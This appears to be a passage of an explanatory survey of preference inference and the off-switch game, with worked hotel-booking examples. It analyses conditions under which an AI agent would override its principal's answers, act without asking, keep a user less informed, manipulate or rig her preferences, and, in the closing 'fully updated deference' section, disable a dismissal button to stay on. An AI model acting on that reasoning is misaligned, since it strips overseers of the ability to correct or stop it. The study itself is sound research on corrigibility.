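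Errors that lean in one direction do more damage than random ones, which average out over many choices. Suppose Alice prefers one hotel but always books the airport motel, because she books late at night on her phone and takes whatever is at the top of the list. The assistant knows that she prefers one of these two, and it assumes that she picks her favourite four times out of five and otherwise slips at random. Each booking multiplies the odds in favour of the motel by four. After five bookings they have grown by a factor of 1,024, and the assistant is nearly certain that she prefers the motel.

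*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) reports two theoretical findings on incorrect models of human behaviour. Skalse and Abate showed that inference with such a model almost always produces an incorrect reward function. A 2023 result adds that, where actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model can lead to an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward, though much depends on the form of the error. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also considers a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the task, so that her behaviour fits a reward close to the true one, and it bounds the learner's error in that case.

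Models of human behaviour also tend to assume that the way a person chooses stays fixed. Alice's first booking in a strange city reveals less about her wishes than her tenth, because by then she knows the city. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) tries to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning, under weaker assumptions than near-optimal choices throughout. *Supervised Reward Inference* drops the fixed human model and learns from data how behaviour relates to goals, which requires training examples whose goals are already known.

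### The inference ceiling

Even when an agent's list of possible goals includes the right one and its principal is perfectly rational, she may be unable to correct the agent in time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show this with building blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person will add one block, and then the robot will add the last. Goal A is to have both new blocks beside the stack, and goal B is to have one beside it and one on top, placed in either order.

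The robot assumes that the person acts as if she were building alone. If she wants A, she has to place her block at the side. If she wants B, the side and the top are equally good, so she picks the side half the time. Let *b* be the robot's probability for A before she moves. After it sees a block at the side, its probability for A is

*b* / (*b* + ½(1 − *b*)) = 2*b* / (1 + *b*).

If *b* is 0.2, the formula gives one third, and if *b* is 0.01, it gives about 0.02. It gives one half only if *b* is one third. If *b* is lower than that, the robot still thinks B more likely after the strongest hint the person can give, so it puts its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. She would do no better by placing her block on top, since that would rule A out. Being more rational would not help her either, because the formula is already for a person who never errs. In general, if she has *k*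 best acts under A and *m* under B, and all *k* are among the *m*, taking one of those *k* acts multiplies the odds in favour of A by at most *m*/*k*.

The limit applies to a single act. In a longer task that kept offering the same contrast, each hint would double the odds of A, and a robot that began at 0.1 would favour A after the fourth hint. The blocks run out before then, and an assistant that books after one message also acts after too few hints.

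The remedy is for the robot to read the person's act as a signal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac build this up in levels, starting with a person who acts as if alone and a robot that learns from her in the literal way just described. Next they imagine a person who anticipates that robot. If she wants B, she now has a reason to put her block on top, because that removes all doubt, whereas a block at the side leaves a larger chance that the robot responds as if she wanted A. If she wants A, she still has to use the side. Each goal now has its own act, so a robot that expects such a person becomes certain of her goal after one move, whatever its prior. Signalling doesn't make her worse off, since B turns out equally well in either order.

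But real people may not be signalling. Suppose the prior for A is 0.1. The literal robot then builds the wrong shape 10 percent of the time, whenever the person wants A. The signal-reading robot never fails with people who signal. With people who don't, it fails whenever someone who wants B uses the side, which is half of 90 percent, or 45 percent of the time. It does better than the literal robot overall only if more than about 78 percent of people signal.

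They may not, because the incentive can be tiny. The anticipating person in the model assumes the robot sometimes chooses badly. With a prior of 0.01 and the level of robot noise used in the paper's illustrations, its formulas imply that someone who wants B gains about 0.017 points by placing her block on top, compared with 2 points for a finished shape. A perfectly rational person would exploit even that small advantage, but an ordinary person probably wouldn't notice it.

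Lazarski and Fernández Fisac mention the objection and reply that, whether or not the model is accurate, a signal-reading robot responds more to what people do and so gives them more control. This is a good point about people who work with the same robot repeatedly, but a weaker one about people using it for the first time. Someone who learns the convention can get either shape from the signal-reading robot every time, while no amount of practice will get shape A out of the literal robot.

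### How well people read each other

Human agents have advantages that a machine may lack, since they often share the principal's culture and sometimes several decades of her life. Medical researchers have measured how well human agents do. When a patient can no longer decide and hasn't named anyone to decide for her, most US states direct doctors to a *surrogate*, usually a relative, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen.

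*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review by Shalowitz and colleagues, covers 16 studies of how well surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. Patients said whether they would want certain treatments in hypothetical situations, such as resuscitation if their heart stopped after months in a coma, and their surrogates separately predicted the answers. Across 151 scenarios, 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers, the surrogates were right 68 percent of the time. Surrogates whom the patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin.

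The figure may well overstate how much surrogates know about patients' wishes. When nearly everyone answers yes to a yes-or-no question, a surrogate can be right most of the time without knowing anything about the patient. In one scenario from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* (2013), 200 patients could choose a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment, and surrogates matched 96 percent of their answers. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who answered yes for everyone would have been right 97.5 percent of the time. Kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement (0 means no better than chance, 1 means perfect), was only 0.18 in that scenario and −0.02 in another.

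A simple rule can predict patients' treatment preferences about as accurately as the relatives who act as their surrogates. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a rule based on surveys of the American public. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 percent chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise refuses it. In the scenarios to which they could apply it, the rule was right in 78.5 percent of cases and surrogates in 78.4 percent. These scenarios were probably easier than average, which would explain why the surrogates did better than their usual 68 percent. The rule is little more than a prior over goals, yet surrogates with years of evidence about the patient did not predict better.

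The 2006 review found that discussing treatment wishes beforehand did not make surrogates more accurate, although *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) lists individual studies in which it helped. *I Wish I Knew* (2025), a study of older adults and their partners, cites evidence that the only apparent effect of such discussions is that surrogates less often answer that they don't know. If that is right, the discussions make surrogates more confident but no more accurate.

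Machines have recently reached about the same level. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants to train three models to predict whether a person would want resuscitation after cardiac arrest. One used demographic data, another the kind of data usually found in medical records, and the third more detailed information about the person's preferences. All three predicted better than the participants' own partners, with an accuracy of up to 70.6 percent. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues propose going further in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), by adapting a language model to each patient's own writings and records. They cite a study outside medicine in which a model built from interviews predicted people's attitudes and preferences about 85 percent as accurately as the people reproduced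 their own answers two weeks later.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalised predictor of patients' preferences faces a dilemma. If a patient's records contain evidence of what she would want, people can read the records themselves, in context. If they don't, the model can at best give a plausible-sounding answer based on what similar people tend to want. The first half of the dilemma is weaker, because faint hints scattered over thousands of messages might together provide evidence that no relative could find by reading. The second half is hard to answer, because it is the familiar problem of mistaking a prior for evidence.

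### When there is no settled goal to find

Some patients also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review in which most patients kept the same wishes about the end of life, but about 30 percent changed theirs unpredictably. A predictor may fail on those patients because the wish it was supposed to predict did not exist yet, rather than because it missed information.

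Sometimes a person has no ranking to discover. Suppose, as before, that Alice has no exchange rate between a night's sleep and a chance at a job. When asked repeatedly, she picks each hotel about half the time. An assistant that assumes she has a utility for everything will conclude that the two hotels are worth the same to her, and that a free breakfast at the quiet one would make her choose it. But she may be just as torn with the breakfast as without it, although she likes breakfast. Single numbers can't represent this, because the bar hotel would have to be worth the same as the quiet hotel both with and without breakfast. More data about Alice would make the assistant's estimates more precise but still wrong, because it would still be assuming that such numbers exist. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* attributes such gaps to values that people cannot place on a common scale.

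In other cases the question produces the answer, as with the social security numbers that changed what people would pay. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that people describe their values differently when the order of the questions changes. An assistant that asks Alice whether she would pay 300 for silence may supply the figure it then records as hers.

An agent can also go beyond influencing answers by accident and profit from doing so. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. In an appendix, they consider an agent that can either leave a person alone or change her so that she pursues some new goal of the agent's choosing. The agent is nearly sure that her old goal is still what counts, but it gives a small probability ε to the view that the new goal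 counts once she has it. Leaving her alone is worth *V*. Changing her is worth

ε × (value under the new goal) + (1 − ε) × (value under the old goal).

Suppose *V* is 6 on a scale of 10 and ε is 0.1. The agent picks an easily satisfied new goal that scores 10, while the score on her old goal drops only to 5.8. Changing her is then worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 5.8 = 6.22, which is more than 6, so the agent changes her even though it is 90 percent sure that this makes things worse. If she is imperfectly rational, the agent can gain even when it has no doubt about her goal, by making her better at pursuing it. The paper acknowledges that its formalism leaves out self-determination, which most people would say the agent violates.

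If the goal is a fixed fact, an agent that updates correctly cannot expect its own evidence to push its beliefs in a chosen direction. If it gives "quiet" a probability of 0.5 and asks a question whose answer will favour one possibility by four to one, the probability goes to 0.8 half the time and to 0.2 the other half, so the average is still 0.5. But the agent can steer what it learns if it counts whatever its learning procedure returns as the goal. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, call a learning process riggable if the agent can push it towards goals that are easier to satisfy, and they show that an agent with such a process may do things that are worse under every goal it considers.

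Suppose the assistant scores each booking by what Alice says she wants on the day it books. Today, after a bad night, she would say "quiet", and the best room available would score 5. On Friday, when her rent is due, she would say "cheap", and one cheap room would score 8. So the assistant waits until Friday, although that room costs more by then. Booking it today would have been better for Alice whether she wants quiet or savings. The paper's remedy is to make the learning process depend only on facts that the agent's actions cannot change. This works for learning the password to Alice's hotel account. It is much less clear what those facts would be when Alice has yet to form a view.

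It is also unclear which of Alice's views should count if they change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard decision model so that a person's reward function can shift over time, partly because of what the machine does. It shows that methods that assume fixed preferences can reward a system for influencing people in ways they would not want. Forbidding all influence would be too strict, since even recommending a good book can change what someone wants. One could judge an outcome by the person's preferences at the start, at the end, or at each moment. The paper compares eight such standards and finds that each either permits undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful.

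### Assumptions that evidence can support

These results are compatible with people knowing a good deal about what others want. People constantly judge what others want and which of their acts are mistakes, and their judgments often agree. The impossibility argument applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a small set of them, together with plenty of data, would be enough to infer what someone wants.

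Nobody can prove an assumption about how people's behaviour relates to their goals from behaviour alone. The best way to support one is to test it where the goal is known independently. Laidlaw and colleagues could reject human models that assumed near-perfect play because they knew which house each Minecraft player was trying to build. A sceptic could reply that the players secretly wanted to build the houses wrong and failed every time, but the same doubt would apply to any inference about what someone wants, including the inference that the sceptic wants to be believed.

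An agent can also find evidence of what its principal wants in how the principal reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who decides to stay in. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he has a better hand. The two goals are exact opposites in that hand, yet both fit what she did. Her reasoning would differ between the two cases, so someone who could read it would know which goal she had, provided that the part labelled "chance of winning" really is an estimate of her chance of winning. Her behaviour in other hands would help too, but only when combined with the ordinary assumptions about people.

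Evidence for an assumption about what a principal wants comes from cases that somebody could check, but the agent may need to rely on the assumption where nobody can. Earp and colleagues face an especially hard version of this problem, because a patient who has lost the capacity to decide cannot confirm what anyone predicts about her. They propose testing predictors on competent people and, where possible, on patients who are about to lose capacity. For these patients, they would compare predictions from earlier data with what the patients say shortly before losing capacity, and again if they recover. Even a patient who recovers may not give the answer she would have given before she fell ill.

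## When does doubt give the agent a reason to let its principal decide?

Unlike a patient who has lost capacity, Alice can correct a wrong prediction about her wishes. Before the assistant books a room, it could show her the booking and let her stop it. An assistant that is unsure what she wants seems to have good reason to do this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalised this idea in a small model, the *off-switch game*, and proved a theorem about it. According to Neth, Russell regards the theorem as an important step towards provably beneficial AI.

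### The off-switch game

The game came from the worry that a machine with a fixed objective will resist interference, including attempts to switch it off. In Russell's example, a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off.

In the game, a robot is considering one action, which is worth *U* to a human. The human knows *U*. The robot wants whatever is best for her but has only a probability distribution over *U*. It moves first and has three options:

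- It can *act* at once and leave her no chance to stop it. The result is worth *U*.
- It can *defer*, which means announcing the action and waiting. If she lets it go ahead, the result is worth *U*, and if she switches it off, the result is worth 0.
- It can *switch itself off*, which is worth 0.

Disabling the off switch counts as acting, and so does any other way of getting around her. The robot's incentive to defer, Δ, is the expected value of deferring minus the expected value of the better alternative. If π(*U*) is the probability that she lets an action of value *U* go ahead, then

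Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0).

Suppose she is rational, so she allows the action when *U* is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Deferring then avoids every loss that acting would cause and secures every gain that switching off would miss. Let the possible gain, *G*, be the probability that the action is good times its average value when it is good. Let the possible loss, *L*, be the probability that the action is bad times the average size of the loss when it is bad. Deferring is worth *G*, acting is worth *G* − *L*, and switching off is worth 0, so Δ is the smaller of *G* and *L*. Neither can be negative, which essentially proves the theorem that deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad.

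Doubt gives the robot a reason to let the human decide only if her decision depends on what she wants. If lightning tripped the off switch at random, the expected value of waiting would be a weighted average of the values of acting and being off, so the robot would do at least as well by picking the better of the two.

### Two versions of Alice's hotel

In Russell's example of Rob and the expensive hotel, which Neth works through, the booking is equally likely to be worth any value from −40 to 60 to Alice, so booking outright is worth 10 on average. There is a 60 percent chance that she would like the hotel, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, and a 40 percent chance that she wouldn't, in which case it is worth −20 on average. If Rob proposes the hotel and lets her decide, she turns it down if she wouldn't like it, so the expected value is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18. This is 8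 more than booking outright because letting her refuse avoids an expected loss of 0.4 × 20.

Now suppose that Rob is more confident and puts the value between −10 and 90. Booking outright is worth 40, and letting Alice decide is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress, even a very confident agent still has a reason to defer. But Rob's gain from deferring has shrunk from 8 to 0.5, so a small nuisance can outweigh it. If answering Rob's message is a bother that leaves Alice worse off by 0.6, Rob should just book.

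### Why learning pays

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem about the value of information, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. An agent can choose now, or it can first learn which of several things *E* is true and then choose. Good showed that

Σ P(*E*) × (value of the best option given *E*) ≥ value of the best option now.

The agent could always ignore what it learns and do what it would have done anyway, which would give it the value on the right. Changing its choice after some answers can only increase that value.

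Neth lists the theorem's assumptions. The agent must maximize expected utility. The information must be free, meaning that getting it changes neither the agent's options nor its utilities. The agent must also be certain that it will update correctly and then choose the best option.

When Alice's answers are always right, Rob has no reason to do anything but obey once he learns her answer. If an answer can be wrong, he may learn it and still have reason not to obey.

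### A principal who makes mistakes

A car that is driving a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the child a big red off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this case to show that a reason to defer depends on how well the other person decides. They model mistakes with a noisy-choice rule,

π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β)),

in which β measures how error-prone the human is. At β = 0 she never errs, and as β grows her decisions approach coin tosses. With β at 10, she would approve a hotel worth 50 to her more than 99 percent of the time, a hotel worth 10 about 73 percent of the time, and a hotel worth −10 about 27 percent of the time. If Rob knew that the hotel was worth exactly 10, asking her would be worth only 7.3, so Rob would book without asking. A robot that has no doubt at all loses by deferring to someone who might get this decision wrong.

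When the robot's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they show that

Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × P(correction).

The first term is the benefit of the human's decisions depending on what she wants. In it, π′ measures how quickly her approval becomes more likely as *U* rises, and σ² measures the robot's doubt. A correction happens when she overrules the robot's best guess, and the second term is the loss from deferring if corrections happened at random.

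Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that gets a noisy estimate of what a customer wants. Giving the robot more doubt than the evidence warranted made it more willing to defer but less useful, and its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

The normal distribution and the particular form of noise are not essential. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, reduce the robot's choice to five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value when good and when bad, and the chance that the human decides correctly in each case. In terms of *G* and *L*, let *f* be the chance that she blocks a good action and *m* the chance that she lets a bad one through. Deferring is then worth *G*(1 − *f*) − *Lm*. It beats acting at once if

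*L*(1 − *m*) > *Gf*,

which means that the losses she prevents outweigh the gains she throws away.

Wängberg and colleagues call this a complete characterization, but it is exact only if the chance of a mistake does not depend on how much is at stake. In the noisy-choice model it does, because people rarely get important decisions wrong. The formula still works if *f* is the share of the possible gain lost through her mistakes and *m* is the share of the possible loss that her mistakes allow.

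### Misheard answers

Rob may receive a wrong answer even if Alice is perfectly rational, because the connection may be bad or she may be lying, perhaps even to herself. For the case where the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, Neth supposes that each answer has a small probability ε of being reversed when it reaches Rob.

If Rob has to obey the answer it hears, it books in two situations. Either Alice likes the hotel and her yes comes through, or she dislikes it and her no turns into a yes. The expected value of obeying is therefore

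0.9(1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

Booking outright is worth 40. Obeying is better only while 41ε is less than 0.5, which means fewer than about 1.2 percent of answers are flipped. The same calculation for Rob's less confident belief gives a much higher limit.

| Value of booking | Book at once | Obey a perfect answer | Obeying stops paying at |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% flipped |
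| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% flipped |

The acceptable error rate depends heavily on which answers are wrong. If Alice instead makes noisy-choice errors, mostly about hotels that make little difference to her, obeying her in the second case is worthwhile until about 8 percent of her answers are wrong. Mistaken approvals matter little in that case, because a bad hotel leaves her only 5 worse off on average, while a mistaken refusal leaves her 45 worse off.

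Suppose 2 percent of answers are flipped. In 1,000 such cases, Rob hears 116 refusals, of which 98 are genuine and 18 are flipped. If it books anyway in all 116 cases, it gains 18 × 45 = 810 and loses 98 × 5 = 490. So Rob expects to do better by booking after hearing no, even though the no is probably genuine.

Good's theorem still holds here. Rob loses nothing by listening, because it can hear the answer and book anyway, which is worth 40, the same as booking without listening. If Rob must obey the answer, it can no longer book regardless, and the value falls to 39.68. An agent can therefore be willing to learn from its principal but unwilling to be bound by what she says.

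Neth accepts that Rob is rational to override unreliable answers, but points out that its conclusion is only as good as its prior. The game appealed to people because a robot that always defers would not need a correctly written reward function. If answers can mislead, the robot's deference depends on its prior over what people want, which is presumably just as hard to get right as a reward function. Neth considers a higher-stakes case from Russell, in which a plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. A robot confident enough in the plan could carry it out without asking.

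This refutes the guarantee, but not the claim that uncertain machines would usually defer. How often they would not defer is an empirical question, and Neth argues that those who rely on the game have given no reason to expect such failures to be very rare. In the example with 2 percent of answers flipped, Rob estimates that obeying loses only 0.32 out of 40, so a designer could require obedience with little loss. But Rob would then defer because of the designer's rule rather than its own doubt.

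### Following orders over time

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives many orders from the same person. In each round, the person orders an action, and the robot then does whatever it thinks best. In their simplified version, the rounds are independent. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, such as quiet and price when choosing a hotel, and the robot has to learn the weights from the orders.

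The best such robot averages the weights over its posterior and picks the action that scores highest. It never does worse on average than a robot that always obeys, since obeying is one of its options. It behaves exactly like the obedient robot only if the human never errs. If the human sometimes errs, an order is one noisy piece of evidence among many. If Alice has ordered rooms in quiet hotels forty times and then orders a room above a bar at two in the morning, the last order is probably a slip.

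A robot becomes less obedient as it learns what a person wants. Milli and colleagues prove that if its estimate of the person's preference weights converges to the true ones, the robot will eventually follow an order only when that order is the best one. People who make more mistakes have more to gain from such a robot, but they must wait longer because their orders are weaker evidence of what they want.

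All this assumes that the robot's model is right. Suppose Rob's list of features leaves out distance from Alice's sister. When Alice orders an expensive, noisy hotel on her sister's street, no weighting of quiet and price makes that the best choice, so Rob treats the order as a mistake and ignores it. Milli and colleagues find that a robot that is missing features is less obedient than it should be, and can do worse than one that always obeys. Extra features that don't matter to the human make the robot more obedient than it should be, but it still does better than one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should prefer a model with too many features over one with too few.

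The paper also proposes a way for a robot to notice missing features. A robot can estimate the weights on its features by maximum likelihood, choosing whichever weights make the orders so far most probable, without any prior. Such a robot should follow nearly every first order it gets, since almost any order is best under some weighting. If it keeps finding first orders that it would refuse, its features are probably incomplete, and it should obey.

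### Agents that avoid information

Some agents do not want to learn. Neth's first example is an agent that maximizes *risk-weighted* expected utility. This theory, which Lara Buchak has defended, lets an agent give extra weight to the worst outcomes. One simple version starts from the worst outcome and multiplies each improvement on it by the square of that improvement's probability.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hotel is worth 10 to Alice with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and that her answers are right 65 percent of the time. An ordinary expected-utility maximizer gets 2 from booking at once and 2.5 from following her answer, so it asks. For the risk-weighted agent, booking at once scores −10 + 0.6² × 20 = −2.8, which is worse than doing nothing. If the agent asks, it ends up with 10 with probability 0.39, with 0 with probability 0.47, and with −10 with probability 0.14.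 That scores

−10 + 0.86² × 10 + 0.39² × 10 ≈ −1.1,

which is also worse than doing nothing, so it would rather not ask. It can't plan to ask and then disregard a yes, either. After a yes, booking would score about 0.8, and the agent knows that it would go ahead. In this case, its refusal to ask does little harm, because it leaves things alone. If leaving things alone were the gamble and booking the safe course, it would book without asking.

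Agents that work with a range of probabilities instead of a single number can avoid information for a related reason. Suppose such an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that Alice wants the hotel, and has no idea how reliable her answers are. If she says yes, the probability that she wants the hotel could be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that prepares for the worst case in its range may prefer not to ask and to keep its original 50% estimate.

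The original theorem still holds for both kinds of agent as long as Alice's answers are always right. Letting her decide then turns out at least as well as either booking the hotel or doing nothing, whatever the hotel is worth to her. An agent should accept that option even under a very cautious decision rule. Caution gives it no reason to avoid asking unless her answers might mislead it.

Neth also worries about agents that doubt their own updating. If an agent gives any probability at all to updating wrongly, then in some decisions it does best to refuse free information. Real agents probably should allow for such errors, because exact updating is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case, and because physical machines can malfunction.

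This problem disappears if the principal's answer takes effect automatically. If Alice's "no" stops the booking by itself, it doesn't matter whether Rob would have drawn the right conclusion from it. But a garbled answer would also take effect automatically. Leaving the final choice to Rob protects Alice against garbled answers but exposes her to Rob's mistakes.

### When the agent knows something the principal does not

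In the original game, the human knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side see something the other cannot. In its main example, a user wants to delete some files, and an assistant has code that might do it. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy (written for 1.0) or modern (written for 2.0). All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

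| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 to her, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. The average over the four combinations is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and consults the user only about modern code. The user gives the same answers as before, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues prove that this is the best the pair can do. So an assistant that shares the user's goal perfectly will sometimes act without consulting her, even though she is perfectly rational.

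If the assistant asked her about legacy code, she would be wrong every time, refusing on version 1.0, where it works, and agreeing on version 2.0, where it fails. She is rational, but because she lacks one fact, she is as poor a judge of legacy code as the toddler is of driving.

The assistant could remedy this by telling her which code it has. Garber and colleagues show that if the assistant can pass on everything it has seen, always deferring is again among the best policies. In this example, the pair would then average 2. More generally, the assistant can always defer if the human already knows everything relevant that it knows. It never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that she knows.

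Between these two extremes, giving the user more information can mean that the assistant should defer less. In a variant of the example, the user's system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. If she sees only the first digit, the pair's best policy is for the assistant to always ask, which is worth 1. If she sees the full number, they can reach 4/3, but only if the assistant runs one of two types of code without asking.

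Limited communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues construct games in which the assistant goes from always deferring to almost never deferring when it can send one additional message. The user can learn something about what the assistant has seen from whether it asks, but only if it does not always ask. An additional message can allow a better joint plan that uses this signal and requires the assistant to act alone most of the time.

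Information can also reduce deference when the user draws no conclusion from the fact that the assistant asked her. Giving such a user more information can even make the result worse, so an assistant might have a reason to keep her less informed.

In these games, the assistant bypasses the human only when that raises their shared payoff. Garber and colleagues argue that a person could still object, because the payoff function may not capture everything the person cares about. They leave open how often situations like their examples arise in practice.

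### Options the principal cannot compare

The games so far give each action a single value. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) starts with a robot that has to estimate these values from a record of the human's choices, such as those between risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot can then make a new recipe, keep to the old one or let the human decide.

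The earlier results also hold in this setting, and if there is any penalty for sending messages, a robot with no doubt about the person's utility never defers, even to a rational person. In 1,000 simulations, a robot learned from 30 noisy choices. It never deferred when it kept only its single best estimate of the person's utility, but it sometimes did when it kept even a rough probability distribution.

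Benavoli and colleagues then let the human have several utilities, as Alice does if she can't say how much sleep a job is worth. One option beats another only if it is better on at least one utility and no worse on the rest. They show that when the human is rational and the robot is uncertain, no alternative beats deferring.

With a single utility, deferring was the best option. When there are several, no option beats deferring, but deferring may not beat any other option. Booking the hotel with the noisy bar may be better for Alice's job than letting her decide, but worse for her sleep. A robot that accepts any unbeaten option could then book without asking. Benavoli and colleagues expect, but haven't proved, that robots will defer more often in such cases, because several utilities are harder to learn than one and leave more doubt.

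### The conditions for deferring

The reason to defer that survives these objections is a conditional one. Consider a single decision about one proposed action, where each possible result has a single value, and an agent that wants what its principal wants and maximizes expected utility. As before, *G* is the possible gain from the action, *L* is the possible loss, *f* is the share of the gain that wrong refusals would destroy, and *m* is the share of the loss that wrong approvals would let through. Misheard answers count as wrong ones. The agent works out all four from everything it knows, including facts that the principal lacks. If asking costs *c*, letting the principal's answer settle the matter is better than acting at once, and better than doing nothing, exactly when both of these hold:

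*L*(1 − *m*) − *Gf* > *c*

*G*(1 − *f*) − *Lm* > *c*

The original theorem is the case in which *f*, *m* and *c* are all zero, so *G* and *L* only need to be above zero. If the agent keeps the final say, asking is worthwhile when the agent expects that being able to change its choice will improve the outcome by more than *c*, provided that it trusts itself to update correctly.

The agent supplies all these numbers itself. If its prior or its model of the human is bad, it can calculate that it should act alone in exactly the cases where its principal most needs to stop it.

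The game also assumes that the agent can learn about the goal only from the principal's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources might disable its switch, learn about the goal elsewhere, and then decide for itself. Whatever the source, *L* falls as the agent becomes convinced that its plan is good. Once *L* reaches zero, the first inequality fails, even if the principal never errs and answering takes no time or effort.

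## Can an agent coherently doubt its own best understanding of its principal?

An agent's reason to defer weakens as it learns, and the agent can foresee this. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used this point to argue against the assistance games that Russell promotes at his Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. They call the difficulty the problem of *fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument and includes a brief debate about it between Russell and Yudkowsky.

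### Observe first, then book

The blog's argument about paperclips and staples also works with hotels. Suppose the assistant thinks Alice wants a quiet hotel, a cheap one or a central one, each with probability one third. The best hotel for each goal is worth 10 under that goal and 0 under the other two. Alice knows her goal but has less time to search, so if she dismisses the assistant and books for herself, she will find a hotel worth 6.

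The assistant starts to book the quiet hotel, and Alice moves to dismiss it. The assistant concludes that she doesn't want quiet, so it now gives each of the other two goals a probability of one half.

| Option | Worth if Alice wants cheap | Worth if Alice wants central | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book the quiet hotel anyway | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Book the cheap hotel | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Book the central hotel | 0 | 10 | 5 |
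| Book a compromise | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Accept dismissal | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Refuse, find out which she wants, then book | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Accepting dismissal is better than booking any hotel now, because Alice, though bad at searching, knows what she wants. The more goals remain possible, the easier it is for her to do better than a guess. With ten equally likely goals and no hotel that suits more than one, a guess would be worth 1 on average.

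But the assistant can also stay on, read her messages until it knows what she wants, and then book. If finding out reduces the payoff by 1, this plan is worth 9 under either goal. In general, let *u* be what the agent would achieve once it knew the goal, *c* the amount that learning the goal takes away from this, and *h* what the principal would achieve alone. The agent prefers to stay on whenever *u* − *c* is greater than *h*. The probabilities of the goals do not appear in this comparison, so the assistant's doubt, however great, gives it a reason to postpone the booking but not to accept dismissal.

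The same reasoning applies before the assistant has learned anything. Suppose it expects to know by Thursday what Alice wants. On Monday, with all three goals equally likely, it already expects 9 from staying on and 6 from being dismissed. If it could disable the dismissal button then without losing anything, it would have a reason to do so. Yudkowsky argues that an agent stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, and that because it can foresee that moment, it will protect itself in advance.

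Russell objects that the off-switch game also applies to watching and waiting. Unless the agent is certain that watching is harmless, it has a reason to let people forbid it. He sees no problem if watching is harmless, but the booking that follows is one. If an assistant is sure its whole plan is worth 9 to Alice, it must conclude that she is mistaken when she tries to dismiss the assistant. She may well be, since she cannot see how good its plan is.

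Alice also might not have to book alone after dismissing the assistant. She could correct it and restart it, which might get her 9.5. An assistant that expects to learn her goal anyway would welcome this as a quicker way to the same result. But if it expected the correction to lead to a different result, it would object, because it would estimate that result to be worse.

Whether this is bad for Alice depends on what she wants. If she wants a cheap hotel or a central one, the stubborn assistant gets her 9 instead of 6, so she is better off for having failed to dismiss it. But if she wants to stay near her sister, a goal the assistant has never considered, it settles on "central", books a hotel worth nothing to her, and prevents her from finding one worth 6. Astral Codex Ten gives an extreme case, in which a machine is certain that people want the universe full of paperclips and is unsure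 only of the colour. Once they tell it that their favourite colour is red, it needs nothing more from them.

### Why making the goal unlearnable does not help

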